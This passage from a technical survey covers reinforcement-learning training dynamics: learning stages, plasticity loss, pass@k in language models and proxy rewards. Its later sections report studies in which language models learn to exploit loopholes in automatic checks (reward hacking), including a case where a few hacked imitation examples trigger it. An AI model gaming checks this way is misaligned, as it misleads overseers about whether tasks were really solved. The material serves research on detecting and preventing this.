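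The designer does not have to write the options' rewards by hand. In another version, one option received the task reward and the others earned reward for visiting states that made the options easy to tell apart. This version learned more slowly but reached a similar final score.

### Why planning appeared and options often did not

A simple explanation is that planning raised the return in Sokoban, whereas the option-critic's tasks did not require options. The experiments support both claims. Erasing the path channels more than halved the Sokoban agent's solve rate, while the robot in the four rooms found an equally short path after its options had collapsed. Options did help in Bacon and colleagues' experiment, where the goal had moved and the agent could reuse what it had learned.

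But training can fail to produce a structure even when that structure would earn more reward. In TreasureDash, options with their own rewards led to a much higher score, but options trained on the task reward alone did not. The network that had to track parity needed to remember the hidden state to earn reward, but A2C failed to teach it to do so.

Whether a network learns to plan or to use subroutines probably also depends on whether a partly formed structure improves its performance. In Sokoban, a plan that reaches one square further can prevent a few more bad pushes, so training can reward each small improvement. The network also suits the game, because the rules are the same at every square and one small pattern of weights can extend a path anywhere on the board. By contrast, a half-learned subroutine may do nothing that single actions can't, and the termination gradient then tends to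 shorten it.

The two cases can't settle the question because they also differ in task, architecture and training length. The Sokoban network trained for two billion steps and the robot for at most 500,000. A better test would be to train the Sokoban network on levels that need no foresight and check whether path channels still form, and to train the option-critic on a series of tasks with shared parts, where reusing an option would raise the total return.

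### Checking what the network has learned

Throughout training, a designer who uses options should record how long each one lasts and how often the agent uses it. An average duration near one step, or near the length of an episode, is a sign of collapse. Options can also last a reasonable time but all do the same thing. Henaff and colleagues checked for this by measuring the overlap between their options' actions on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (redundant), and found values between 0.02 and 0.39. The designer can also retrain with every option forced to end after one step. If neither the return nor the speed of learning drops, the longer options are not contributing much.

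To test for plans, the designer can train one probe on the network's activity and another on the raw observation, then alter the activity and count how often the behaviour changes as predicted. Random changes of the same size are an essential comparison. In tests by Bush and colleagues, they produced the desired route in up to a third of levels, so a 30% success rate for the targeted changes would have been weak evidence of a plan.

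If the network has memory, the designer can also show it the same observation for several steps before it acts, and compare the results on easy and hard problems. Bush and colleagues tested checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training this way, and found that the agent benefited reliably from the extra steps only once its plans could be decoded well with the probes. But a small benefit does not rule out planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit on medium levels slowly shrank after about 200 million training steps, perhaps because the agent had learned when to pause by itself. On hard levels, the benefit persisted.

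## Deciding how long to train when the reward is right

QuantEcon's shop needed five million steps to learn its pattern of large orders and long pauses, even though its reward was correct throughout. When the reward is right, more training usually brings a policy closer to the optimum, but progress is often uneven. An agent may keep one simple policy for a long time and then quickly switch to another. Very long training can also damage a network's ability to learn and make a language model's answers less varied.

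### A policy that changed in stages

The cheese-finding task of Elliott and colleagues is small enough to measure these switches exactly. The agent moves on an open 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken, for reaching the cheese. There are only 14,520 combinations of agent and cheese positions, so the researchers could compute the regret of any policy without sampling. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that follows it.

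In their main run, γ was 0.98. The paper says that the cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, although its stated settings imply 40%. In the other episodes the cheese could be anywhere. The agent passed through three policies, and the researchers estimated the complexity λ of each from 25 runs:

| Policy | What the agent does | Mean estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Up-left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
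| Corner | Takes a direct route to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a direct route to the cheese | 329 |

A direct route to the corner can pass through the cheese only if the cheese is neither below the agent nor to its right, which is true of about 29% of random placements on this grid. At the 40% setting, a policy of heading for the corner therefore finds the cheese in roughly 58% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest. The agent still followed this policy for a long time. If training had stopped after 2,000 of the roughly 8,100 updates, the final agent would have headed for the corner.

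The researchers also varied γ and the placement of the cheese, running each of 12 combinations 14 or 15 times. A higher γ delayed the switch to the corner policy. With the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes, according to their fitted formula, the switch comes at about 740 updates for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98. At γ = 0.99, the agent went from the up-left policy to the optimal one without adopting the corner policy.

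A policy from the middle of training may therefore follow a different rule from the final policy, rather than a rough version of the same one, and its faults may show little about the final policy's faults.

### Why a simple policy can win at first

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages by the trade-off between regret and complexity. Apart from smaller terms, their idealised Bayesian learner favours, after n episodes, the policy with the lowest free energy:

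F = n × regret + λ log n

A policy has a low λ if many nearby settings of the network's weights perform almost equally well. Such a policy is easy to find, so it has an advantage early in training.

Suppose the three policies have the regrets and complexities below. The numbers are invented, but the complexities are close to the measured ones.

| Policy | Regret | λ | F at n = 1,000 | F at n = 10,000 | F at n = 100,000 |
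|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-left | 0.3 | 30 | **507** | 3,276 | 30,345 |
| Corner | 0.1 | 130 | 998 | **2,197** | 11,497 |
| Cheese | 0 | 330 | 2,280 | 3,039 | **3,799** |

The preference switches between two policies when

n / log n = difference in λ / difference in regret

For the up-left and corner policies, the right-hand side is 100/0.2 = 500, so the switch comes after about 4,170 episodes. For the corner and cheese policies, it is 200/0.1 = 2,000, so the switch comes after about 19,800 episodes.

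The switches are abrupt because the odds between two policies depend exponentially on the difference in F. At 4,000 episodes, the up-left policy is trillions of times more likely than the corner policy. By 4,500, the corner policy is more likely by an even larger factor.

Under the formula, the learner can also skip a stage. If the corner policy's regret were 0.22 instead of 0.1, the learner would go directly from the up-left policy to the cheese policy after about 9,100 episodes. It may have skipped the corner policy this way at γ = 0.99, where wasted moves reduced the return only slightly and the corner policy had less of an advantage over the up-left one.

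The theorem applies to an idealised learner that compares all policies at once. It does not cover ordinary gradient training, which adjusts one set of weights in small steps. The theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds on the grid but fails in the shop, where a run of high demand can push profit above the optimal expected profit. For policies that are only locally optimal, a further condition on the variance has to hold.

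The experiments matched the theory's predictions, but they used one environment, one type of network and one algorithm. The formula is a good reason to expect stages, but a designer can't yet use it to calculate how many episodes a real agent needs.

### A solvable model of slow starts

*RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy simple enough that one can derive how it learns on average. The agent has a single layer of weights. In each episode it receives T random observations and answers each with one of two actions. A fixed "teacher" network defines the correct actions, and the agent earns a reward only if all T are correct. Unlike in most real tasks, its actions do not affect what it observes next.

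Let ρ measure how closely the agent's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance P of a correct action, and the chance of a reward, are then

P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

chance of reward = Pᵀ

At the start, ρ is about 0 and P is one half, so with T = 12 only one episode in 4,096 earns a reward. The equation for learning speed contains the factor Pᵀ⁻¹, which is about 640 times as large once P reaches 0.9. The expected reward therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. Longer episodes lengthen the delay. A designer who judged the run during this delay could easily blame the reward or the network.

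A penalty for failed episodes shortens the delay, because the agent then learns from failures too. It does not change the optimal policy, since making every action correct still earns the most. But if the penalty is large, learning can instead settle on a much worse policy, and more training does not help once it has. For some combinations of reward and penalty, this happens with high probability. A penalty just below the level where this starts to happen also slows the final approach to the good policy.

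Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rewarded episodes with at least n correct actions out of 13. A lower n made early learning faster but left the agent less accurate in the end, because rewarding episodes that include mistakes strengthens the mistakes along with the correct actions. The best way to combine speed and accuracy in the model is to start with short episodes, then lengthen them and shrink the step size as the agent improves.

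The researchers tested the trade-off on a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent had to survive for 100 steps by moving left or right. Agents with four lives per episode learned faster than agents with one life. But when both were tested with a single life, the agents trained with one life eventually did better. They also learned to put more weight on dodging projectiles.

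The evidence from Pong is less complete because the runs ended before any agent had reached its final accuracy. Agents had to keep returning the ball for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps to earn a reward, and stricter requirements slowed learning, as predicted. By the end of the runs, agents required to last 70 steps were starting to improve faster than those required to last 50, but those required to last 90 had not yet overtaken the others.

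The more lenient reward may therefore give the better policy when the training budget is short, and the stricter reward when it is long. A comparison at one budget does not show which reward is better at another.

### How the network divides up the states

The estimated complexity of the cheese-finding policies rose more than tenfold during training. The map from states to actions may not have become far more intricate, because a more direct measure of that map grew much less on other tasks.

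Many policy networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network divides the states into regions, and within each region the action (before any limits or randomness) is a linear function of the state. A base-stock policy needs only two regions, one where the order falls with slope −1 and one where it is zero, while a policy that treats many situations differently needs more.

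In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted how often an agent's path through the states crossed from one linear region to another. They trained 18 network shapes with PPO on four simulated movement tasks, for two million steps and with five seeds each. To separate changes in the network from changes in behaviour, they recorded the final policy's paths and counted the crossings of earlier checkpoints along those same paths. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% during training.

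The number of crossings along the agent's current path rose quickly from near zero during training. But the path's length grew by a larger factor as the agent learned to move, so the number of crossings per unit of length fell.

Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly fine-tunes the regions the network already has instead of adding many new ones near the final path. The density of regions depended mainly on the number of neurons, with a small effect of depth. Networks trained to imitate finished policies did not show the same increase, so the increase seems to depend on reinforcement learning or on how the network starts. A rising region count is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy has the intended structure. The position of the boundaries is more informative, because a base-stock policy with its boundary in the wrong place has the right number of regions but the wrong stock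 level.

### When long training damages the network

A network can gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call plasticity loss. The signs Rawat lists are units that have stopped responding, growing weights, and internal features that become too similar to one another. Not all of these signs occur together.

A ReLU unit can get stuck at zero during training. Suppose a network has a single ReLU unit that sets the order to max(S − x, 0), where x is the current stock and S is a learned target. If a bad update makes S negative, the order is zero at every stock level. Small changes to S then have no effect on the order, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct the mistake. A larger network has other units to compensate, but it loses capacity as more of them get stuck.

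Agents that learn from stored experience can also give too much weight to their early steps, which Rawat describes as primacy bias. If an agent takes a million steps, stores them all and trains on 256 random ones after each step, it will train on step 1,000 about 1,770 times on average but on step 900,000 only about 27 times. The early data come from a poor policy, and the network may adapt to them so strongly that it learns less from better data later.

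The usual remedy is to periodically reset part or all of the network to random weights while keeping the stored experience. Recent evidence suggests that this helps mainly on difficult tasks. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three control tasks with different amounts of noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as the observations became noisier. Combining resets with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activity, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

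Plasticity loss was strongest early in training, so a designer can't avoid it just by stopping sooner. Noise could speed up plasticity loss on harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss, and fixing one may not fix the other.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes plasticity loss to two mechanisms that arise as the training data change, and proposes Sample Weight Decay, which can be added to existing algorithms. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to the spread of the policy's random actions. Changing the amount of exploration may therefore also change how long the network can keep learning.

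In a policy collapse, an agent that had been performing well suddenly gets much worse. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) proposes preventing this in continual learning by resetting only part of the network. Any reset can temporarily make the policy worse, so a designer should not deploy a checkpoint saved just after one.

A flat training curve can mean that the policy is optimal, that it is between stages of learning or that the network has lost plasticity. The designer can test for plasticity loss by training a copy of the network and a newly initialised one on the same new targets, such as random labels. If the copy learns them much more slowly, plasticity loss is a likely cause. If it learns them just as well, a longer run or better exploration is worth considering.

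### Whether longer training gives language models new abilities

Researchers disagree about what longer training adds to language models, even when a program can check every answer. Some think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Others think enough training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose training changes p from 30% to 90% on one problem and from 2% to 0.1% on another:

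| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is far better if it has one attempt and far worse if it has 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

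Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses did not explain the results. Making the trained model's answers as random as the original's narrowed the gap in pass@k but did not close it. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its pass@k for both small and large k.

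The weight changes are small and simple, which also fits the view that reinforcement learning adjusts existing abilities. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest pattern of change in each weight matrix and rescaled it. This recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. The changes from reinforcement learning were also 10 to 100 times smaller than those from training on written solutions. This does not prove the view, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on long answers.

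Two results from 2026 also support this view, though neither is strong evidence. *What Broke & Why* reports that 200 steps of training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, which would fit these figures, the fall amounts to one problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved them all, but easy problems like these are the least likely to reveal a new ability. The same paper found that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and concludes that long training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

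*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) presents more direct evidence for new abilities. It selects problems that the original model had not solved in 256 attempts and finds that some became solvable during training. This comparison needs a control, because chance alone can produce the same result. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and it would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 even without training.

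A second experiment in that paper avoids this difficulty by comparing scores on whole benchmarks. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's. Training on problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256, and easier problems tended to lower it more. The paper therefore attributes the loss of variety to overtraining on easy problems, not to reinforcement learning itself.

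*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both views could be partly right. It argues that training on simple sub-tasks can build solutions to complex problems that the original model could not solve. Suppose a problem requires ten steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If training on single steps raises their success rate to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

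However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no useful signal from problems the model never solves, and needs additional structure, such as easier versions of those problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that the result depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's existing ability.

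The evidence so far suggests that long training on problems a model already solves mostly makes it more consistent, and can make its answers less varied. It also suggests that training on problems the model rarely solves, or on parts of them, can extend what it can solve within a realistic number of attempts. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish a limit for larger models or much longer training.

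### Choosing a checkpoint by structure and return

Since a policy can change abruptly, the designer should save checkpoints throughout training and test each one for return and structure. Elliott and colleagues automated the structural test. For each checkpoint, they listed the probability of every action in every state and measured the distance from this list to the nearest policy of each type. If the distance was below 15% of its maximum, they counted the checkpoint as having reached the corresponding stage. For a stock-ordering policy, the designer could measure how far its orders are from those of the best-fitting base-stock rule.

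This test takes much less compute than estimating λ, which took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, while training the agent took about three hours. But λ can reveal changes that don't appear in behaviour. After the agent had learned the cheese policy, its estimated complexity gradually fell although its actions hardly changed, so the network was apparently developing a simpler representation of the same policy.

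Suppose tests of a stock-ordering policy, whose orders should never rise with stock, gave these results:

| Training steps | Profit per period | Violations in visited states | Violations over the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 151.0 | 4% | 9% |
| 2 million | 156.4 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 4 million | 156.9 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 8 million | 157.0 | 0.2% | 5% |

If each profit figure has a standard error of 0.3, the last three do not differ reliably. The checkpoint at 4 million steps is the best choice, because it breaks the rule far less often in unfamiliar states than the checkpoint with the highest profit, and the difference in profit between them is probably noise. Running every checkpoint on the same sequence of demand would make the comparison more precise.

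The more checkpoints a designer compares, the more likely the best one was merely lucky. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors of this size, the highest measured profit will be about 0.56 too high on average. The designer should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on new episodes.

A plateau in the return is not enough reason to stop training. On a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, the designer can check whether any regret remains. On the full task, at least one run should continue for several times the planned budget to see whether another stage follows. Runs may move between stages at different times, so a fixed number of steps can produce the intended policy with one seed and a policy from an earlier stage with another. If the reward is only a proxy, a longer run also risks reward hacking.

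The best checkpoint of a language model also depends on how people will use the model. If users see only one answer, pass@1 on new problems matters more. If a program generates 100 answers and can check which are correct, pass@100 matters more, and an earlier checkpoint may be better even though its single answers are less reliable.

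## Setting network size and training length when the reward is imperfect

When the reward is a proxy, a larger network or longer training can move the policy further from the intended one. A small network, or one early in training, may reach only policies that do reasonably well under both the proxy and the true reward. With more capacity or training, the agent may also find policies that increase the proxy reward but reduce the true reward.

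### Nine proxy rewards in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic test of this. In its four simulations, an agent steers some of the cars in a stream of traffic, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers chose a true reward for each simulation but trained the agents on proxies, nine in all. They varied the number of network parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000 and recorded both the proxy and true rewards.

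They sorted the proxies into three types:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right quantities but gives some of them too much or too little weight.
- **Wrong quantity.** The proxy measures the same idea in a different way, such as average speed in place of commuting time. The paper calls this an ontological misspecification.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the system, such as the speed of cars near one junction.

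| Simulation | Proxy | Type | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Quantity | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Fell abruptly |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | Weights | No harm |
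| COVID | Political cost left out | Quantity | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No harm |
| Riverraid | Survival with few shots replaces the score | Quantity | No harm |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Quantity | Fell gradually |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. Proxies with wrong weights lowered it in one case out of four, and proxies with wrong quantities did so in three out of four, but nine examples are too few to establish a general difference.

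The clearest case is a car that has to merge onto a highway with 20 other cars. The true reward depends on commuting time, but the agent trains on a proxy, the average speed of all cars. If the car merges, the others slow down and all 21 drive at 22 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second and the average over all 21 is 23.8, so stopping earns more proxy reward. However, the average journey over one kilometre takes 45 seconds if the car merges at once, and about 69 seconds if it first waits for ten minutes.

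In the simulation, the smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the other cars. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car instead. Proxy reward jumped and true reward dropped at that size, so a designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the change.

The other failures depend more on what counts as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions imposed before people see signs of an outbreak may be politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit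 for about every 4,200 units. A patient who cared more about health than cost might well choose the larger network's treatment.

### Proxies that did no harm

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully and so survived longer, and the plane earned points by passing checkpoints even when it did not shoot. Both rewards therefore rose together. (Some agents did find a fault in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe.)

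Network size and training length need separate tests, because a proxy that does no harm in one may still fail in the other. The proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as the network grew, but when an agent trained on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of the agent's actions, by rounding the acceleration more or less coarsely in the traffic simulation, and the quality of its observations, by changing how many people were tested in the COVID simulation. Finer actions lowered the true reward, and more testing lowered it slightly. The proxy reward hardly changed in either case, so these results do not show the agent increasing the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. More precise control may have given the agent more ways to earn the same proxy reward, including some that earned less true reward.

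A proxy reward can also be unsafe even when it correlates highly with the true reward. In most of the simulations, the correlation was positive even where the true reward fell, although it was weaker for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking in terms of this weakening, where the two rewards correlate under a base policy but the correlation breaks down as training optimises the proxy. A designer who measures the correlation only at the start will overestimate the proxy's reliability.

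### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost no proxy is safe applies to the set of all stochastic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper, restates a companion theorem about finite sets of policies. Under a mild condition, any true reward has a proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses the order of any two. For example, if the only available policies are merging clumsily and merging smoothly, average speed is a safe proxy. Adding a third policy, stopping the car, makes that proxy unsafe. Even a small network can represent infinitely many policies, so the finite-set theorem does not give a safe network size, but it shows why limiting the available policies can help.

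*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect of longer optimisation geometrically. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a cleaning robot has one hour and is idle at first. The proxy gives a reward of 2 per hour spent on floors and 1 per hour spent on windows. The true reward gives 1 per hour for floors and 2 for windows.

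If training raises the proxy as steeply as possible, the time spent on floors grows twice as fast as the time spent on windows. Both kinds of work are useful, so the true reward rises too. The robot fills the hour when it spends 40 minutes on floors and 20 on windows, which gives a proxy reward of 1.67 and a true reward of 1.33. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from windows to floors. It ends up spending the whole hour on floors, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1.

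Each policy corresponds to a point in a space of visit frequencies, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. While the policy is inside this solid, training can move it straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

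Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated problems, with up to 512 states in one family. They chose true and proxy rewards at random and computed the policies exactly, varying how strongly the proxy shaped them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. The fall was less severe for agents with short discount horizons.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the two rewards, and training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy's visit frequencies falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. For the cleaning robot, the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 0.6. The rate is 1 while there is idle time and drops to 0.32 when the hour is full, so the rule stops training exactly when it should. But a designer who wrongly believed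 the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.26, which is below 0.32, and training would continue to the worse policy.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments when the bound was correct. It also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a fall under every possible true reward within the angle. The rule is therefore most useful where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement. It is hard to apply to a large network because it requires estimates of both the angle and the visit frequencies.

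### When language models start to exploit a loophole

For language models, the equivalent of the stopped car is often an answer that passes an automatic check without solving the problem. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded how this behaviour spreads in 325 training runs on programming problems, in environments where the check has known loopholes. The runs used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and 33 recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, among other things. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

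How often a model used the loophole before training poorly predicted the onset, and some models with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach it. The onset also varied noticeably between runs of the same recipe, so a single run in which the model doesn't use the loophole is weak evidence that the recipe is safe.

Two training choices had clearer effects on the onset. Sampling more answers per problem made it earlier, because training can strengthen a rare behaviour only after it occurs. If 1% of answers use the loophole, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 about a 47% chance. Giving the model easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The paper suggests that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few honest answers earn a reward that could compete with the loophole.

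Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset for a model without training it. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It then repeatedly draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for all problems. The researchers fitted the update rule to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset under eight recipes for the larger one. The only measurements they took from the larger model beforehand were of its behavior before training.

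The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. One of the eight recipes had zero error in both averages, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator was hardly better than the real runs at predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most when choosing a safe training length.

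Its main use may be to compare recipes. The researchers designed new problem orders, picked four that did well in simulation, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and the models legitimately solved 4.7% more problems before it began. The ordinary orders included an easy-first order, so the advantage over a random order alone may be smaller. The new orders only delayed hacking, so a designer would still have to stop training in time.

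### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier source of the problem. In its puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The training check had a loophole, but a separate program could determine exactly whether the model had solved the puzzle. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to use the loophole.

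They then added a common first stage, in which the models imitated 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, used the loophole. These solutions stayed in the data because the researchers, as many projects do, kept every solution that passed the proxy check. After imitation, the models hardly ever used the loophole. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B came to use it in over 96% of its answers, and its true score fell. It had not learned to use the loophole when trained without the imitation stage.

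The imitation stage itself could have caused the hacking, so Khalifa and colleagues repeated the experiment without the bad solutions. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any version they compared. The bad solutions therefore caused the hacking in this model, although a designer who tested it just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of their effect.

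By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B kept to honest solutions, and two smaller models hacked in less than 20% of answers. A higher share of bad examples affected the smaller models more. With 2,000 examples in total, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of answers whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it started sooner when the share was higher. For two other small models, a 5% share also led to a lower final rate.

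### Hacking that disappears and comes back

An early check can also mislead when a model's first attempts to cheat fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems with a loophole in the check. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs:

1. In the first 10 steps or so, many answers tried to exploit the check, but most of the attempts failed.
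2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they returned to the loophole with a method that worked, and it soon dominated.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the check on 99.9% of test problems where it could, although the hacking would have seemed to be over at step 20. With the loophole closed, it solved only 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without a loophole.

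Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to too little reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still reached it. When they limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models returned to the loophole sooner at lower limits. Problems that the model can sometimes solve may therefore reduce hacking as well as speed up learning. The order of problems still matters, since hacking began earlier in the SimHack runs when training started with easy problems.

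### Whether a smaller model is safer

Evidence from language models on how size affects reward hacking is mixed. In one environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain size, at a rate of 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. In the Countdown experiments, some of the smaller models were more resistant to hacking, but so was Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the two models that hacked without any bad examples had only 3 billion parameters.

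Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that model size had almost no effect on reward hacking. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited rubric items that three stronger models unanimously rejected. On the medical questions, with a weak grader, this share rose by roughly 25 percentage points from about 39% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Improving the grader helped far more than changing the model's size within this range.

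A designer can train networks of several sizes on the same proxy reward and choose the one with the highest true reward. A smaller network may be a reasonable choice if it performs the task well enough and the larger one has begun to exploit the proxy. But shrinking the network also removes useful abilities, and it doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, which a later, larger model could exploit.

### Choosing when to stop

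The most direct safeguard is a true measure that training never uses. Suppose a model learns to write programs, and the proxy is the share of answers that pass the training check. At each checkpoint, the designer also runs the model's programs for 400 other problems through a more thorough check that the model cannot influence. The numbers are invented:

| Training step | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
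|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| 50 | 34% | 31% | 3 |
| 100 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| 150 | 58% | 39% | 19 |
| 200 | 81% | 30% | 51 |
| 250 | 96% | 8% | 88 |

Choosing by the proxy alone would select step 250, by far the worst policy. The true score is highest at step 150, but with 400 problems its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so steps 100 and 150 are practically equal. Step 100 is the better choice because the gap between its proxy and true scores is smaller. If the training check accepts every correct program and the two sets of problems are equally hard, wrong programs make up 7/45, or 16%, of the accepted answers at step 100 and 19/58, or 33%, at step 150.

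In real runs, the true score can rise and then fall as training continues. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a loophole. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true score peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training problems and to zero after two. A checkpoint from the peak would have kept all of the real improvement.

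Stopping there also gives up whatever the model might still have learned. In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers first trained the model briefly on clean solutions, then let reinforcement learning change the weights only in the directions this training had used. The true score was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. Where such a method works, a designer can train longer instead of settling for an early checkpoint.

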